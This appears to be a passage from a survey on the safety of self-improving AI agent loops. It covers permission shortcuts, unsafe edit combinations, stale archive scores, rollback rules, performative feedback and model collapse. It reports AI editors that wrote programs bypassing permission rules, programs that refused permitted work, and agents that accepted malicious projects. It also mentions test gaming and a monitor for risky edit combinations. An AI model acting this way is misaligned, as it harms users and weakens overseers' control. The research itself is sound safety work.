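| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6% → 93.3% (HumanEval) | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
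| Outside tools (Qwen3-235B) | – | Malicious projects refused | – | 7.28% | 69.0% |

None of the remedies for weights, memory or workflow restored the original level of safety. The memory instruction did not reduce performance on the one task measured, as the agent still solved 60 percent of the SWE-bench tasks. The warning about outside tools had the largest effect, but the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. Before the workflow remedy can be applied, someone must find out which step in the evolved workflow causes the harm. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers propose a code scan before storage and a second check before each reuse, but they tested neither.

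### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

Testing each change separately before accepting it may not prevent misevolution, because two changes can each pass and still be unsafe together. Suppose an agent follows the rule that members of an authorised group may use the bank accounts on file. One edit to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and another edit adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each edit is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

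Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a compositional safety failure in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, and tested whether it occurs when nobody plants it. They built an agent on Qwen3-32B and used published methods to produce edits to its memory, prompts, skills and tools. For each request and pair of edits, they ran the agent four times: with neither edit, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the agent was safe with neither edit, and was both safe and able to do the task with each edit alone. They recorded a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both edits active and they could confirm from the record of its actions that the combination was responsible.

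| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Failures | Eligible triples | Failures that needed all three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (simulated banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In the 18 triple failures, every single edit and every pair had been safe. Testing all pairs would therefore have missed them.

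The percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is in deployed agents, and Zhang and colleagues don't offer them as an estimate of that. The AgentDojo cases used 60 variants of one refund calculation and only 11 edits, which could form ten pairs, so many of the 22 failures repeat the same few combinations. The failures do show that the problem can occur with ordinary edits, so passing a test one edit at a time doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe.

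Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. If memory, prompts and skills, and tools each hold *n* items, the number of combinations with at most one item from each group, and items from at least two groups, is

$$3n^2 + n^3$$

With ten items in each group, there are 1,300 combinations, and one new memory adds another 120. Many of these never matter because the agent doesn't use the items together.

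Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent runs. Their monitor keeps a map of which items might interact. When an edit adds an item, the monitor searches related items for likely interactions, and a small language model discards implausible groups. If the agent later uses every item in a group for one decision, the monitor checks the resulting action before it takes effect.

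With the monitor, two of the 22 failures on AgentDojo remained, none of the two on Agent-SafetyBench and one of the 19 on Agent Security Bench. Checking every action left one failure in total but added 80 to 140 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 33 for the monitor. SHE, an existing method that re-tests the whole scaffold after an edit, left 12. The monitor had an advantage in these tests because its safety check used the benchmark's own definition of a violation. A company deploying it would first have to write that definition.

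### A permission that is no longer valid

A change can also become unsafe after it has passed every test, even if the agent isn't edited again. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must have permission for each protected action. The original agent asks the permission service every time, which adds 12 units of overhead per request in one of the paper's tests. An edit makes the agent store the answer and ask again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. Reading that number adds one unit. For ten requests in a row with no change in permission, the checks add 120 units in the original agent and about 21 with the shortcut.

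The shortcut passes all the tests because, at this point, the version number changes whenever permission does. Then the service introduces delegated permission, which lets one user pass access on to another. If the first user loses access, so does the second, but the second user's token keeps the same version number. The edited agent therefore keeps acting for someone who no longer has permission. The founder stays correct because it checks permission every time.

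Zhang and colleagues tested this on small programs that handle requests while permissions change. A language model, which they call the editor, rewrote the program over several rounds to make it use fewer resources, proposing two candidates per round. They told the editor to preserve all the permission rules. A separate record of every action showed whether the program had done anything unauthorised. A program could not pass by refusing everything, because full correctness also required it to complete permitted work.

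The first experiment had 72 histories, each a separate run of the loop, split equally among three editors. After four rounds under the complete original tests, the researchers introduced either delegated permission or a new classification of resources, with matching documentation and tests. At that point, 22 of the 24 histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were using an unsafe program. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs were safe but tended to refuse permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did every founder.

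In another experiment with unchanged rules, all 792 of GPT-5.6 Sol's selected programs were correct, so its editing is not careless in general. Its shortcuts were valid under the old rules, so no test of those rules could have rejected them.

This also means that passing earlier tests is not a reliable reason to return to an old version. The researchers took the most recent program in each archive that had passed all the original tests and ran it under the new rules. Of the 72 programs, 20 were unsafe and another 15 made other errors, so a loop that went back to its last approved version would have made a mistake in nearly half of the cases.

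### When old scores keep an unsafe program in use

An archive makes the problem worse if the loop never updates the archived scores. A program's historical score is the one it got when the loop first tested it, and its current score is the one it gets on today's tests. The two can differ greatly after a rule change, so the loop must keep track of which one it is using.

Zhang and colleagues examined this in 48 further histories. They combined their permission tasks with OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs, and with the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 made the edits. The new permission rule took effect after eight rounds. The researchers then compared what would run if the loop chose from the archive by historical scores versus current scores.

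With historical scores, 22 of the 48 histories kept an unsafe program in use through round 100. (The match with the 22 programs in the first experiment is a coincidence.) Each of those histories also had a correct program in its archive. In one, the loop kept selecting a program from round 3 even though the archive already held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. The round 3 program had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the current tests.

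In a separate test, the researchers re-tested the stored programs at round 20, updated the scores and the feedback that the editor saw, and let the search continue to round 60. In the history just described, this refresh replaced the unsafe program with the one from round 13 before the editor wrote any new code. The table shows counts out of 48 histories. The independent tests, which neither the editor nor the selection rule had access to, combined events in new ways.

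| Scores used | Round | Unsafe, main tests | Fully correct, main tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 60 | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed at round 20 | 60 | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |
| Historical | 100 | 22 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Current, for choosing what runs | 100 | 0 | 48 | 6 | 42 |

All 22 persistent failures on the main tests occurred with GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 24 histories, the editors worked with Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules, and there the failures occurred with Sonnet 4.5. Using historical scores kept an unsafe program in 12 of these histories, while using current scores kept none.

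These results show that the Darwin Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents and storing scores includes no step for refreshing old results when the tests change. They don't show that the system itself has deployed unsafe agents, because the researchers used three of its functions and supplied their own rule for choosing which program runs.

The first experiment also separated the choice of what to edit from the choice of what to run. When the loop made both choices by historical scores, 22 of the 72 histories ended with an unsafe program in use. Re-testing only the version to be edited did not change that number, but re-testing only the version to be run reduced it to zero on the main tests, even though some histories were still editing unsafe programs. Re-testing the version to be run required 23 percent more tests per history.

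### What runs when every candidate fails

Current tests can identify an unsafe program without removing it from use. In many of the experiments, the loop followed what Zhang and colleagues call the keep rule:

$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best program in } A_g & \text{if } A_g \text{ is not empty} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if } A_g \text{ is empty} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_{g-1}$ is the incumbent and $w_g$ is the program that runs next. $A_g$ contains whichever of the incumbent and the two candidates pass the tests in round *g*. If all three fail, $A_g$ is empty and the incumbent stays, even though the tests have just shown that it is faulty.

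The support company's gate has the same gap. If a new refund policy makes both the current and the rewritten skill files wrong, the agent will still use the current ones to answer customers the next morning.

The researchers compared the keep rule with a founder fallback, which runs the founder whenever nothing passes. They gave both rules the same 42 faulty programs and the same candidates. All the options failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as editor and in eight with Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left an unsafe program running and the fallback restored a correct one. The rules guarantee this outcome when the founder is correct, so it is more informative to ask how often a loop gets into this position.

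Across 198 histories that began with correct programs, the loop ran an unsafe program 346 times after full testing began. Each time, it had rejected both candidates and kept the same failed code. The number depended heavily on the editor, with Qwen3 Coder accounting for 345 of these runs and Sonnet 4.5 for one. The unsafe runs came from nine of the 36 starting points, so they are mostly a few failures that lasted many rounds.

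Running the founder is safe only while the founder meets the current rules. Validated rollback is more general because the loop searches its archive for a program that passes the current tests and runs that one. If none passes, the loop has to pause. The researchers tested this case in 24 histories by adding a requirement for receipts that no existing program met, including the founder. The editor produced a correct program in one round in 23 histories and in two rounds in the other. During that extra round, the loop ran an unsafe program under the keep rule and nothing under the alternative rule.

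### Which version the editor should repair

A loop can edit a program other than the one it runs. To test whether the starting point of a repair matters, Zhang and colleagues gave the models that had produced the 42 faulty programs six rounds to try to fix them. In one condition the editor revised the faulty program, and in the other it started again from the founder. Both conditions used full tests, full feedback and the keep rule.

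After six rounds, 14 of the 42 histories were still unsafe when the editor revised the faulty program, compared with one when it started from the founder. With less detailed feedback, the numbers were 20 and 4. A likely reason is that the faulty program already contains the bad shortcut, which the editor has to find and remove. In one recorded case, the program checked the scope of a user's consent, the number of uses left and the expiry date, but not whether the user had withdrawn consent. Adding one comparison fixed this. The cost on a four-request test then rose from 16 to 50 units because the program now asked the user each time.

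The advantage was largest for Qwen3 Coder and nearly disappeared with stronger editors. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair the same 42 programs, at most one remained unsafe from either starting point. Even these editors sometimes took several rounds, so a fallback was still needed to keep unsafe programs from running until they were repaired.

Editing the founder doesn't prevent failures. It mainly helps by giving the editor a cleaner version to recover from. In a different set of 72 histories about user consent, 61 became unsafe at some point when the editor revised the incumbent, and 63 when it revised the founder. By the end, 33 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second were safe.

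### The price of keeping a loop safe

If safety checks removed all the savings, there would be little reason to run the loop. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the savings remained in 288 sets of matched histories, each 12 rounds long, across four kinds of permission task. Some conditions used only half of the tests for the first three rounds, and others used all of them from the start. They calculated savings relative to the founder, excluding the cost of testing.

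| Condition | Fully correct at the end, of 288 | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the incumbent, half the tests at first | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder, half the tests at first | 269 | 47.9% |
| Add a guard that blocks unauthorised actions | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 | 43.5% |
| All tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |

The largest savings came partly from programs that broke the rules. In the consent tasks, editing the incumbent had reduced costs by 70.6 percent after three rounds, but only 15.3 percent of the programs were safe by then. An unsafe program replaced a safe one 61 times in these tasks, and the cost fell in 60 of those cases, so an observer who saw only the cost would have thought the loop was working well.

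The guard prevented every unauthorised action, but 35 of the final programs still failed to complete permitted work. Validated rollback and full testing avoided both problems and kept more than two thirds of the savings. Testing is worthwhile only if each version does enough work to offset it. When each version handled a single batch of requests, the tests used more than the edits saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost with validated rollback, including tests, was about 65 percent of the founder's.

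### Applying the results to a loop

These experiments suggest that a loop's designers should choose separately which version to run, which version to edit and which old results to trust. The company with the support agent could record the refund policy and test tickets used for each archived score. When either changes, the company would re-test a version before letting it answer customers. If the current files and every candidate fail, the company could use an archived version that passes the current tests, or hand tickets to its staff until a version passes. The nightly rewrite could still start from the founder if that produces better repairs. None of this requires a better model, and the company can set these rules before the loop begins.

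However, the rules work only as well as the tests they rely on. After the score refresh, all 48 programs passed the main tests, but the independent tests found that three were unsafe and two had other errors. One of the unsafe programs stored a separate permission decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. When it re-checked request A after a change, it updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision for request B look current. No main test covered that order of events.

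Zhang and colleagues' tasks are also much simpler than the work of most deployed agents. The programs had clear permission rules and, with one exception, a founder known to be correct. The editors never changed, so the results don't cover a loop that rewrites its own method of editing. The programs couldn't alter their tests either, so the results don't cover the ways an agent might game its evaluation. The tests gave a plain pass or fail, whereas many loops must use statistical rules to decide which changes to accept, because their scores are noisy.

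The team's one experiment on more natural tasks gave a weaker result. Agents handled simulated conversations for an airline and a shop, and the loop revised their instructions and how much of the conversation they kept. In one test, a customer withdrew permission for a change. After four more exchanges on neutral subjects, the agents proposed the forbidden change in 42 of 224 trials before self-improvement and in 40 of 224 after six rounds of it. The loop neither repaired this fault nor made it clearly worse.

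## Loops that learn from data they have influenced

Feedback from deployment depends on which version of the agent is running, while a fixed test set is the same for every version. If the support agent starts explaining how to restart a router, some customers will fix the next fault without writing in. The tickets used for next week's nightly rewrites then depend partly on this week's rewrites. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes between changing a model and deploying it, because only deployment shifts the data. The company can test a hundred candidates on its 200 old tickets without affecting any customer, but each version it deploys changes the data the next one learns from.

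### Performative prediction

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced a mathematical framework for this kind of feedback. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes. Their distribution map, $D(\theta)$, gives the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. Repeated retraining fits a new model to those data, deploys it and starts again:

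$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here *z* is one observation and ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula gives the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data the current model produced.

Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities. The first is the sensitivity of the distribution map, ε, which limits how far the data move when the model changes:

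$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

*W*₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature, which makes the loss a bowl with a single lowest point. If εβ/γ is below one, retraining converges to a unique point, $\theta_{PS}$, at this rate:

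$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta_{PS} \rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_{PS} \rVert$$

So εβ/γ acts as a contraction factor. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing if any of its assumptions fails.

Suppose the support agent also books engineer visits and stores one number, the length of the slot. Every night, the company replaces this number with the average length of that day's visits. Engineers take longer when they have more time, so a visit lasts on average 20 minutes plus half the booked time. With squared error as the loss, β/γ is 1, and the sensitivity is 0.5. A slot of 60 minutes becomes 50, 45 and 42.5 minutes on successive nights and approaches 40, where the slot matches the average visit. If each booked minute added 1.2 minutes to the visit instead, the slot would grow from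 60 to 92, 130 and 176 minutes and keep growing.

The 40-minute slot is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data it produces, but it may not be the best choice for the company. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when its effect on the data is included. Suppose the company's loss is the squared booking error plus 10 points for each minute of an engineer's time. A 40-minute slot leads to 40-minute visits on average, for a loss of 400 points. A 30-minute slot leads to 35-minute visits, for a loss of 375 points, with 25 from the error and 350 from the time. (Random variation between visits adds the same amount to both.) Retraining never finds the 30-minute slot because it treats the lengths of past visits as given.

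### When the feedback is strong

The 2020 theorem covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, *s*, and *b* times the current prediction. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining gives

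$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

This converges from any start if and only if the size of *b* is below 1 + δ.

In the example with runaway bookings, *s* is 20 and *b* is 1.2. A penalty of δ = 1 makes the slot approach 25 minutes. With a 25-minute slot, visits last 50 minutes, so the loop settles on a slot half as long as the visits. Hardt notes that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, not its absolute size. If router swaps had an *s* of 20 and new cables an *s* of 40, their slots would settle at 25 and 50 minutes. This preserves their order and ratio, which is enough for ranking skill files but not for booking an engineer.

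Two rounds of retraining can be enough to measure the strength of the feedback. In the convergent example, the slot first fell by 10 minutes and then by 5, so *b*, the ratio of the second change to the first, is 0.5, and the company could set the slot to 40 minutes immediately. This calculation requires exact averages and assumes that the agent's influence stays constant. If customers or engineers change for other reasons in the meantime, the ratio no longer isolates the agent's effect.

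Averages from real tickets also contain sampling error, and the loop passes part of that error on. An estimate that is too high on Monday produces longer visits on Tuesday. If each round adds a sampling variance of $\sigma^2$ and multiplies earlier errors by *c*, the variance *V* settles where

$$V = \sigma^2 + c^2 V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-c^2}$$

With *c* at 0.57, the standard error is 22 percent larger than one calculated from a single round's data. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, simulated a loop with feedback of that strength. The 95 percent confidence intervals that ignored inherited error contained the correct value for the current round only 88.8 percent of the time, while those that included it did so 94.7 percent of the time. An interval based on the first round alone contained the eventual stable point in 4.4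 percent of runs.

Gao and colleagues also tested a small language-model system in which the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed fixed and could answer in a fast or a slow mode. The system made five attempts at each mathematics or general-knowledge question, and a router picked the mode for each attempt at random, using probabilities it had learned. The mode of the best attempt became the label for retraining the router, so the router influenced its own training data. The feedback was mild, with a measured contraction factor of 0.066. Average utility, which is correctness minus a small penalty for length, rose from 0.483 to 0.500, and almost all of the gain came from the mathematics questions.

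At a factor of 0.066, three rounds would remove nearly all of the initial gap, but the theoretical bound that the team used took 55 rounds to fall below 0.001. A designer who relied on the bound alone would have greatly underestimated how quickly this loop settles. Even in a loop that settles this quickly, a nominal 95 percent interval from the first round missed the stable point in about 15 percent of runs. The router used only five features of each question, and its loss met the theorem's conditions. The experiment therefore supports applying the theory to numerical settings in a scaffold, but provides little evidence about rewriting the scaffold's text or code.

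### Customers who stop writing

The support agent's success also affects how often each problem appears in its data. Suppose that 100 customers a day have a refund problem and 100 have a slow connection. The agent solves every refund problem with one reply, but each round of replies solves only half of the connection problems, and customers with an unsolved problem write again until the agent solves it. The company then receives 100 refund tickets and 200 connection tickets a day. The nightly rewrite therefore uses twice as many tickets about connections as about refunds, although both problems are equally common. The agent solves 75 percent of problems on the first attempt but only 67 percent of tickets.

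This bias does less damage if the loop estimates each kind of ticket separately. In Hardt's model, deployment can change how often each kind appears in any way without affecting where retraining ends up, as long as no kind disappears from the data. Gao and colleagues guard against that in their router by giving each mode at least a 10 percent chance of being chosen on every attempt.

The reassurance doesn't extend to bias within one kind of ticket. Suppose that 80 of 100 refund customers are satisfied. One in ten of the satisfied customers leaves a rating, and half of the others do, so the company receives 8 good ratings and 10 bad ones, or 44 percent good. A new skill file then makes the conversations more tedious. Only 70 customers are satisfied, and only one in ten of the other 30 stays long enough to leave a rating, so the company receives 7 good ratings and 3 bad ones. Measured satisfaction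 has risen from 44 to 70 percent, while actual satisfaction has fallen from 80 to 70 percent. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

The 200 old tickets don't have this problem because nobody can drop out of them, but they represent the customers the company had when it collected them. To find out about current customers, the company could phone a random sample of everyone who wrote in, whether or not they left a rating. It would also need to contact some customers who have stopped writing, since they may have stopped because their problem was solved or because they cancelled their contract.

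### Training on the agent's own output

A model that trains on text it has written influences its data even more directly. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeated training on the unfiltered output of earlier models can make a model lose the distribution it started with, an effect they called model collapse. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their account, rare cases disappear first, and later the outputs shrink to a narrow range.

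A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Each round draws some numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. A small sample usually lacks extreme values, so the fitted standard deviation is on average slightly too small. After 100 rounds, the average standard deviation falls to about 6 percent of the original with 10 numbers per round, and to about 78 percent with 100. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that in any number of dimensions the spread shrinks exponentially to zero, and more slowly with larger samples.

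If the support agent replaced the example replies in its skill files with its own replies every night, the files would lose their examples of unusual requests first. Rewriting without feedback had a similar effect in Chen's experiment, though sampling did not cause it.

Bertrand and colleagues also prove that enough real data can prevent collapse. Each round of their loop trains on the same real data plus λ generated items for each real one. The loop converges if it starts close enough to the best available model and

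$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{L d}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the best available model and the real data, α is the curvature of the training objective near that model, and *L* limits how much the curvature varies with the data. (The paper's conclusion prints 1 instead of 1/2, which doesn't match the theorem.) If the model can fit the real data perfectly, *d* is zero and λ must be below 1/2, so generated items must make up less than a third of the mix. The contraction factor is then at most λ/(1 − λ), which is one third when there is one generated item for every four real ones.

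This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the theorem assumes unlimited samples. For finite samples, the paper proves only that, under a further assumption, the loop stays near the best model with high probability. In its experiments with image models, a diffusion model trained on small photographs remained stable even with equal amounts of real and generated data, but on faces it was stable only with λ below 0.5. Training on generated images alone degraded every model.

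Hardt derives a much weaker requirement for language models. If training reproduces the next-word probabilities of its data exactly, a round with a share *h* of fresh real data multiplies the distance from the real distribution by 1 − *h*. Unless some round uses only real data, the model converges if and only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} h_t = \infty$$

A constant share of 10 percent reduces the initial error to a tenth in 22 rounds. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink the error toward zero, but shares of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on never remove about 58 percent of it.

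This generous assumption removes sampling error from Hardt's model, and sampling error is what causes the bell curve to shrink. With no real data, his model predicts that the language model stays exactly as it is, whereas *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case. The calculation therefore tests whether fresh data can correct an initial error, but it doesn't establish how much fresh data a finite training run needs.

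### Keeping the old data

A loop can also keep all earlier data and add each round's output to the pool. In earlier studies reviewed by *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), performance degraded without limit when new data replaced the old, but the degradation stayed bounded when the data accumulated.

Accumulation has a cost that the word "bounded" conceals. Old mistakes stay in the pool as well, and new evidence becomes an ever smaller part of it. Hardt shows that if each round adds *r* units of real data and *g* units of generated data, the initial error shrinks in proportion to

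$$t^{-r/(r+g)}$$

When each round adds equal amounts of real and model-generated data, the error falls to roughly a tenth of its starting value after 100 rounds. If only 10 percent of the additions are real, the same drop takes more than ten billion rounds, assuming the initial pool is the size of one round's additions. It takes 22 rounds if the loop instead mixes 10 percent fresh real data with the latest model's output and discards all older data. A company has reason to keep old tickets if it is worried about losing rare cases, and to give recent, independently checked tickets more weight if its founder started out wrong.

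Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data, so a model could improve every round and still count as collapsed. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. Bertrand and colleagues ask whether a retrained model stays near a given point, which it could do even if more data no longer improved it.

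Another remedy is to check generated data before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the results of repeated retraining depend on the verifier's quality. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a loop for language models that selects generated instructions and has a strong, verified labeller answer them. Each round then starts again from the original base model and trains it on all the verified data so far, so mistakes in the previous round's weights can't carry over directly. Editing the founder similarly kept old faults out of the repairs in the permission experiments.

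### When one line changes everything

These theorems don't fit scaffold edits well. Changing "and" to "or" in a refund rule alters one word but could reverse thousands of decisions, so a small distance between two texts doesn't imply a small distance between the data they produce. Measuring distance by behaviour, as drift does, solves that problem, but the convergence proof also assumes that each round finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which a language model rewriting a skill file doesn't do. Neither the condition εβ/γ < 1 nor the convergence rate therefore carries over to free-text edits. The warnings about biased samples and inherited errors still apply, because they depend on where the data come from, not on how the agent changes.

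Abrupt responses also occur with ordinary numerical models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes Wisconsin schools that give students extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Graduation rates jump at that cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can produce a large change in the outcome. In such cases, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach.

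The support agent could end up in the same position with two versions of one line. One version tells customers with a slow connection to restart the router, and the other sends an engineer. Suppose that when every customer gets the restart advice, people learn to do it themselves, and a restart would fix only 30 percent of the remaining tickets. When every customer gets an engineer, a restart would fix 70 percent. If the loop picks the line that would have suited more of the day's tickets, it switches every night, and each day's line suits only 30 percent of the tickets.

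Farina and Perdomo show that mixing versions can restore stability without any assumption about how the data respond. Their theorem applies to any no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best single version in hindsight. If the company picks at random among all the versions such an algorithm has deployed, no single alternative does noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. Such algorithms usually adjust numbers under a convex loss, and the theorem doesn't make a coin toss between two text files stable. In the router example, tossing a coin every night still suits 30 percent of tickets, while either line alone would have suited half of the same tickets.

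The company can get closer to the theorem's conditions by adjusting the share of tickets that each version handles, which makes the effect on customers gradual even though the edit is as abrupt as before. Suppose that the share of restart faults falls steadily from 70 to 30 percent as more customers get the restart advice. Each night the company raises the share of customers who get that advice by half the amount by which the day's share of restart faults exceeds 50 percent, or lowers it by half the shortfall. Starting from 100 percent, the share who get restart advice falls to 90, 82 and 76 percent and approaches 50, where neither line has an advantage and half of the tickets get the right response.

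The number of deployments matters when a loop can go live only once a night. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) find a stable mixture for convex losses in roughly *m* log(1/τ) deployments, where *m* is the number of adjustable parameters and τ is the tolerated error. For five parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 23 nights, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Their earlier method could take on the order of 10,000. If the loss is strongly convex and the feedback is weak enough that εβ/γ is at most one, the company could replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters. Averaging works for thresholds and routing probabilities but has no equivalent for two skill files.

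Any such stability is also relative to the versions the loop compares. A third line, telling the agent to ask which router lights are on before it decides, might suit nearly every ticket, but the loop would never find it by adjusting the share between the first two.

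## When gains die out and when they compound

The router loop stopped improving once it found the best split between its two lines, because it couldn't add a third. How long any loop keeps improving depends on how much higher its score can go and whether the loop can add new options.

### Why gains on a bounded score shrink

Suppose the support agent scores 70 out of 100 on the old tickets and the gate never accepts a lower score. Let $g_k$ be the gain in round *k*. Each gain is the difference between two successive scores, so when we add the gains up, every score cancels except the first and the last:

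$$g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K = P(S_K) - P(S_0) \le 100 - 70 = 30$$

The loop's gains add up to at most 30 points, no matter how many rounds it runs. It can therefore gain a full point or more in at most 30 rounds, and a tenth of a point or more in at most 300. For any size of gain, however small, the loop eventually stops making gains that large, so its gains shrink to zero.

The proof needs only a maximum score and a gate that accepts no losses. If scores can fall, the agent could keep gaining and losing the same five points forever, because the maximum limits only the net gain. The proof also doesn't show when the gains will come, so the agent could stay at 70 for a year and then rise to 95 in one night.

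Gains from the same run can seem to die out on one scale and compound on another, so shrinking gains on a score don't always mean that progress is slowing. Suppose each rewrite halves the share of tickets the agent gets wrong, from 16 percent to 8, 4, 2 and 1. The score rises by 8, 4, 2 and then 1 point. Meanwhile, the average number of tickets per mistake doubles each time, from about 6 to 100, and has no maximum.

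### When the ceiling can move

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* starts from the same proof and examines what determines the maximum. The reachable set contains every version the loop could reach under its own rules. In the paper, these are drafts of a program that a coding agent keeps revising.

The argument assumes that every round raises expected quality. If no reachable version has a quality above *B*, the gains add up to at most *B* minus the starting quality, so they shrink to zero. If every round instead gains at least some fixed amount, quality eventually passes any *B*, which can't happen if the ceiling is fixed. The conclusion is that a loop levels off while its reachable set stays fixed, and can avoid levelling off only if the set keeps growing.

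Quality can grow without limit only if the score has no maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, a loop that starts at 0.70 and gains 0.01 every round would reach the top after 30 rounds. Gains on any benchmark that reports a percentage must therefore shrink, even if the reachable set grows forever. The researchers acknowledge that an open-ended goal would break their assumption of a fixed maximum.

An agent can write a new tool every round and still level off. If the first tool raises the share of tickets it solves by 8 percentage points, and each later tool adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 16 points.

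The next assumption is that an agent can enlarge its reachable set by editing its scaffold while the model's weights stay frozen. The paper's example is an agent that can't tell whether its patches work because one test fails at random. The agent writes a script that runs the test in isolation and keeps the script for later rounds, so it can then check patches it couldn't check before.

The last assumption is that the weights set a final ceiling, the best quality the model can reach with any scaffold it can construct. Under both assumptions, a loop with a frozen model must level off eventually, though perhaps not smoothly. Suppose 12 percent of the support agent's tickets are about network outages and the agent can't see the network's state. Better skill files can raise its score to at most 88. If the nightly rewrite is also allowed to write scripts, it could add one that reads the network's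 status page, and gains would resume months after they seemed to have ended.

Nobody has measured whether either assumption holds. On a percentage score, the final ceiling adds information only if it is well below 100, and nobody knows how to calculate it from the weights. Even with a frozen model, the ceiling doesn't apply if the agent can write a tool that calls a stronger model, because the agent's own weights no longer set the limit.

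The paper also claims that adding agents doesn't raise the best possible result, because picking the best of several answers can't beat the best answer that any one agent could give. This is true for a single task, but the average over many tasks can still rise. If two agents each solve a different half of the tasks and a reliable test picks the correct answer, together they solve all of them. Without such a test, they need a vote, which fails if most agents make the same mistakes. In 30 sets of results from two Claude models on 55 tasks, a majority was wrong on 23 of the tasks.

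### Evidence from benchmark runs and daily work

A coding agent revised its fixes for those 55 bug reports, which come from a smaller version of SWE-bench, in up to four rounds. The experiment ran each report five times with every combination of two models and three kinds of feedback, for 1,650 runs in total. The average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 with Claude Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

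The theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear without any limit on the agent's ability. If an agent had a constant 30 percent chance of solving each unsolved task, it would solve 30 percent of all tasks in the first round, 21 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third, because fewer tasks remain each time. Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so the ones that remain are harder. The scaffold never changed in this experiment, so the results can't show whether scaffold edits enlarge the reachable set.

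The second set of data covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. The number of lines changed fell by about 23 percent from one saved change to the next. In 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools, it fell by about 14 percent. People usually make large changes first and small corrections later, so the decline isn't evidence of a limit specific to AI. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of improvement, since a one-line correction can be more valuable than a much larger change.

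The researchers propose a more decisive experiment but haven't run it. They would test the same frozen model with four scaffolds. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search the code, and the fourth can write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. Every task would go through every round, even after the agent solves it. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts.

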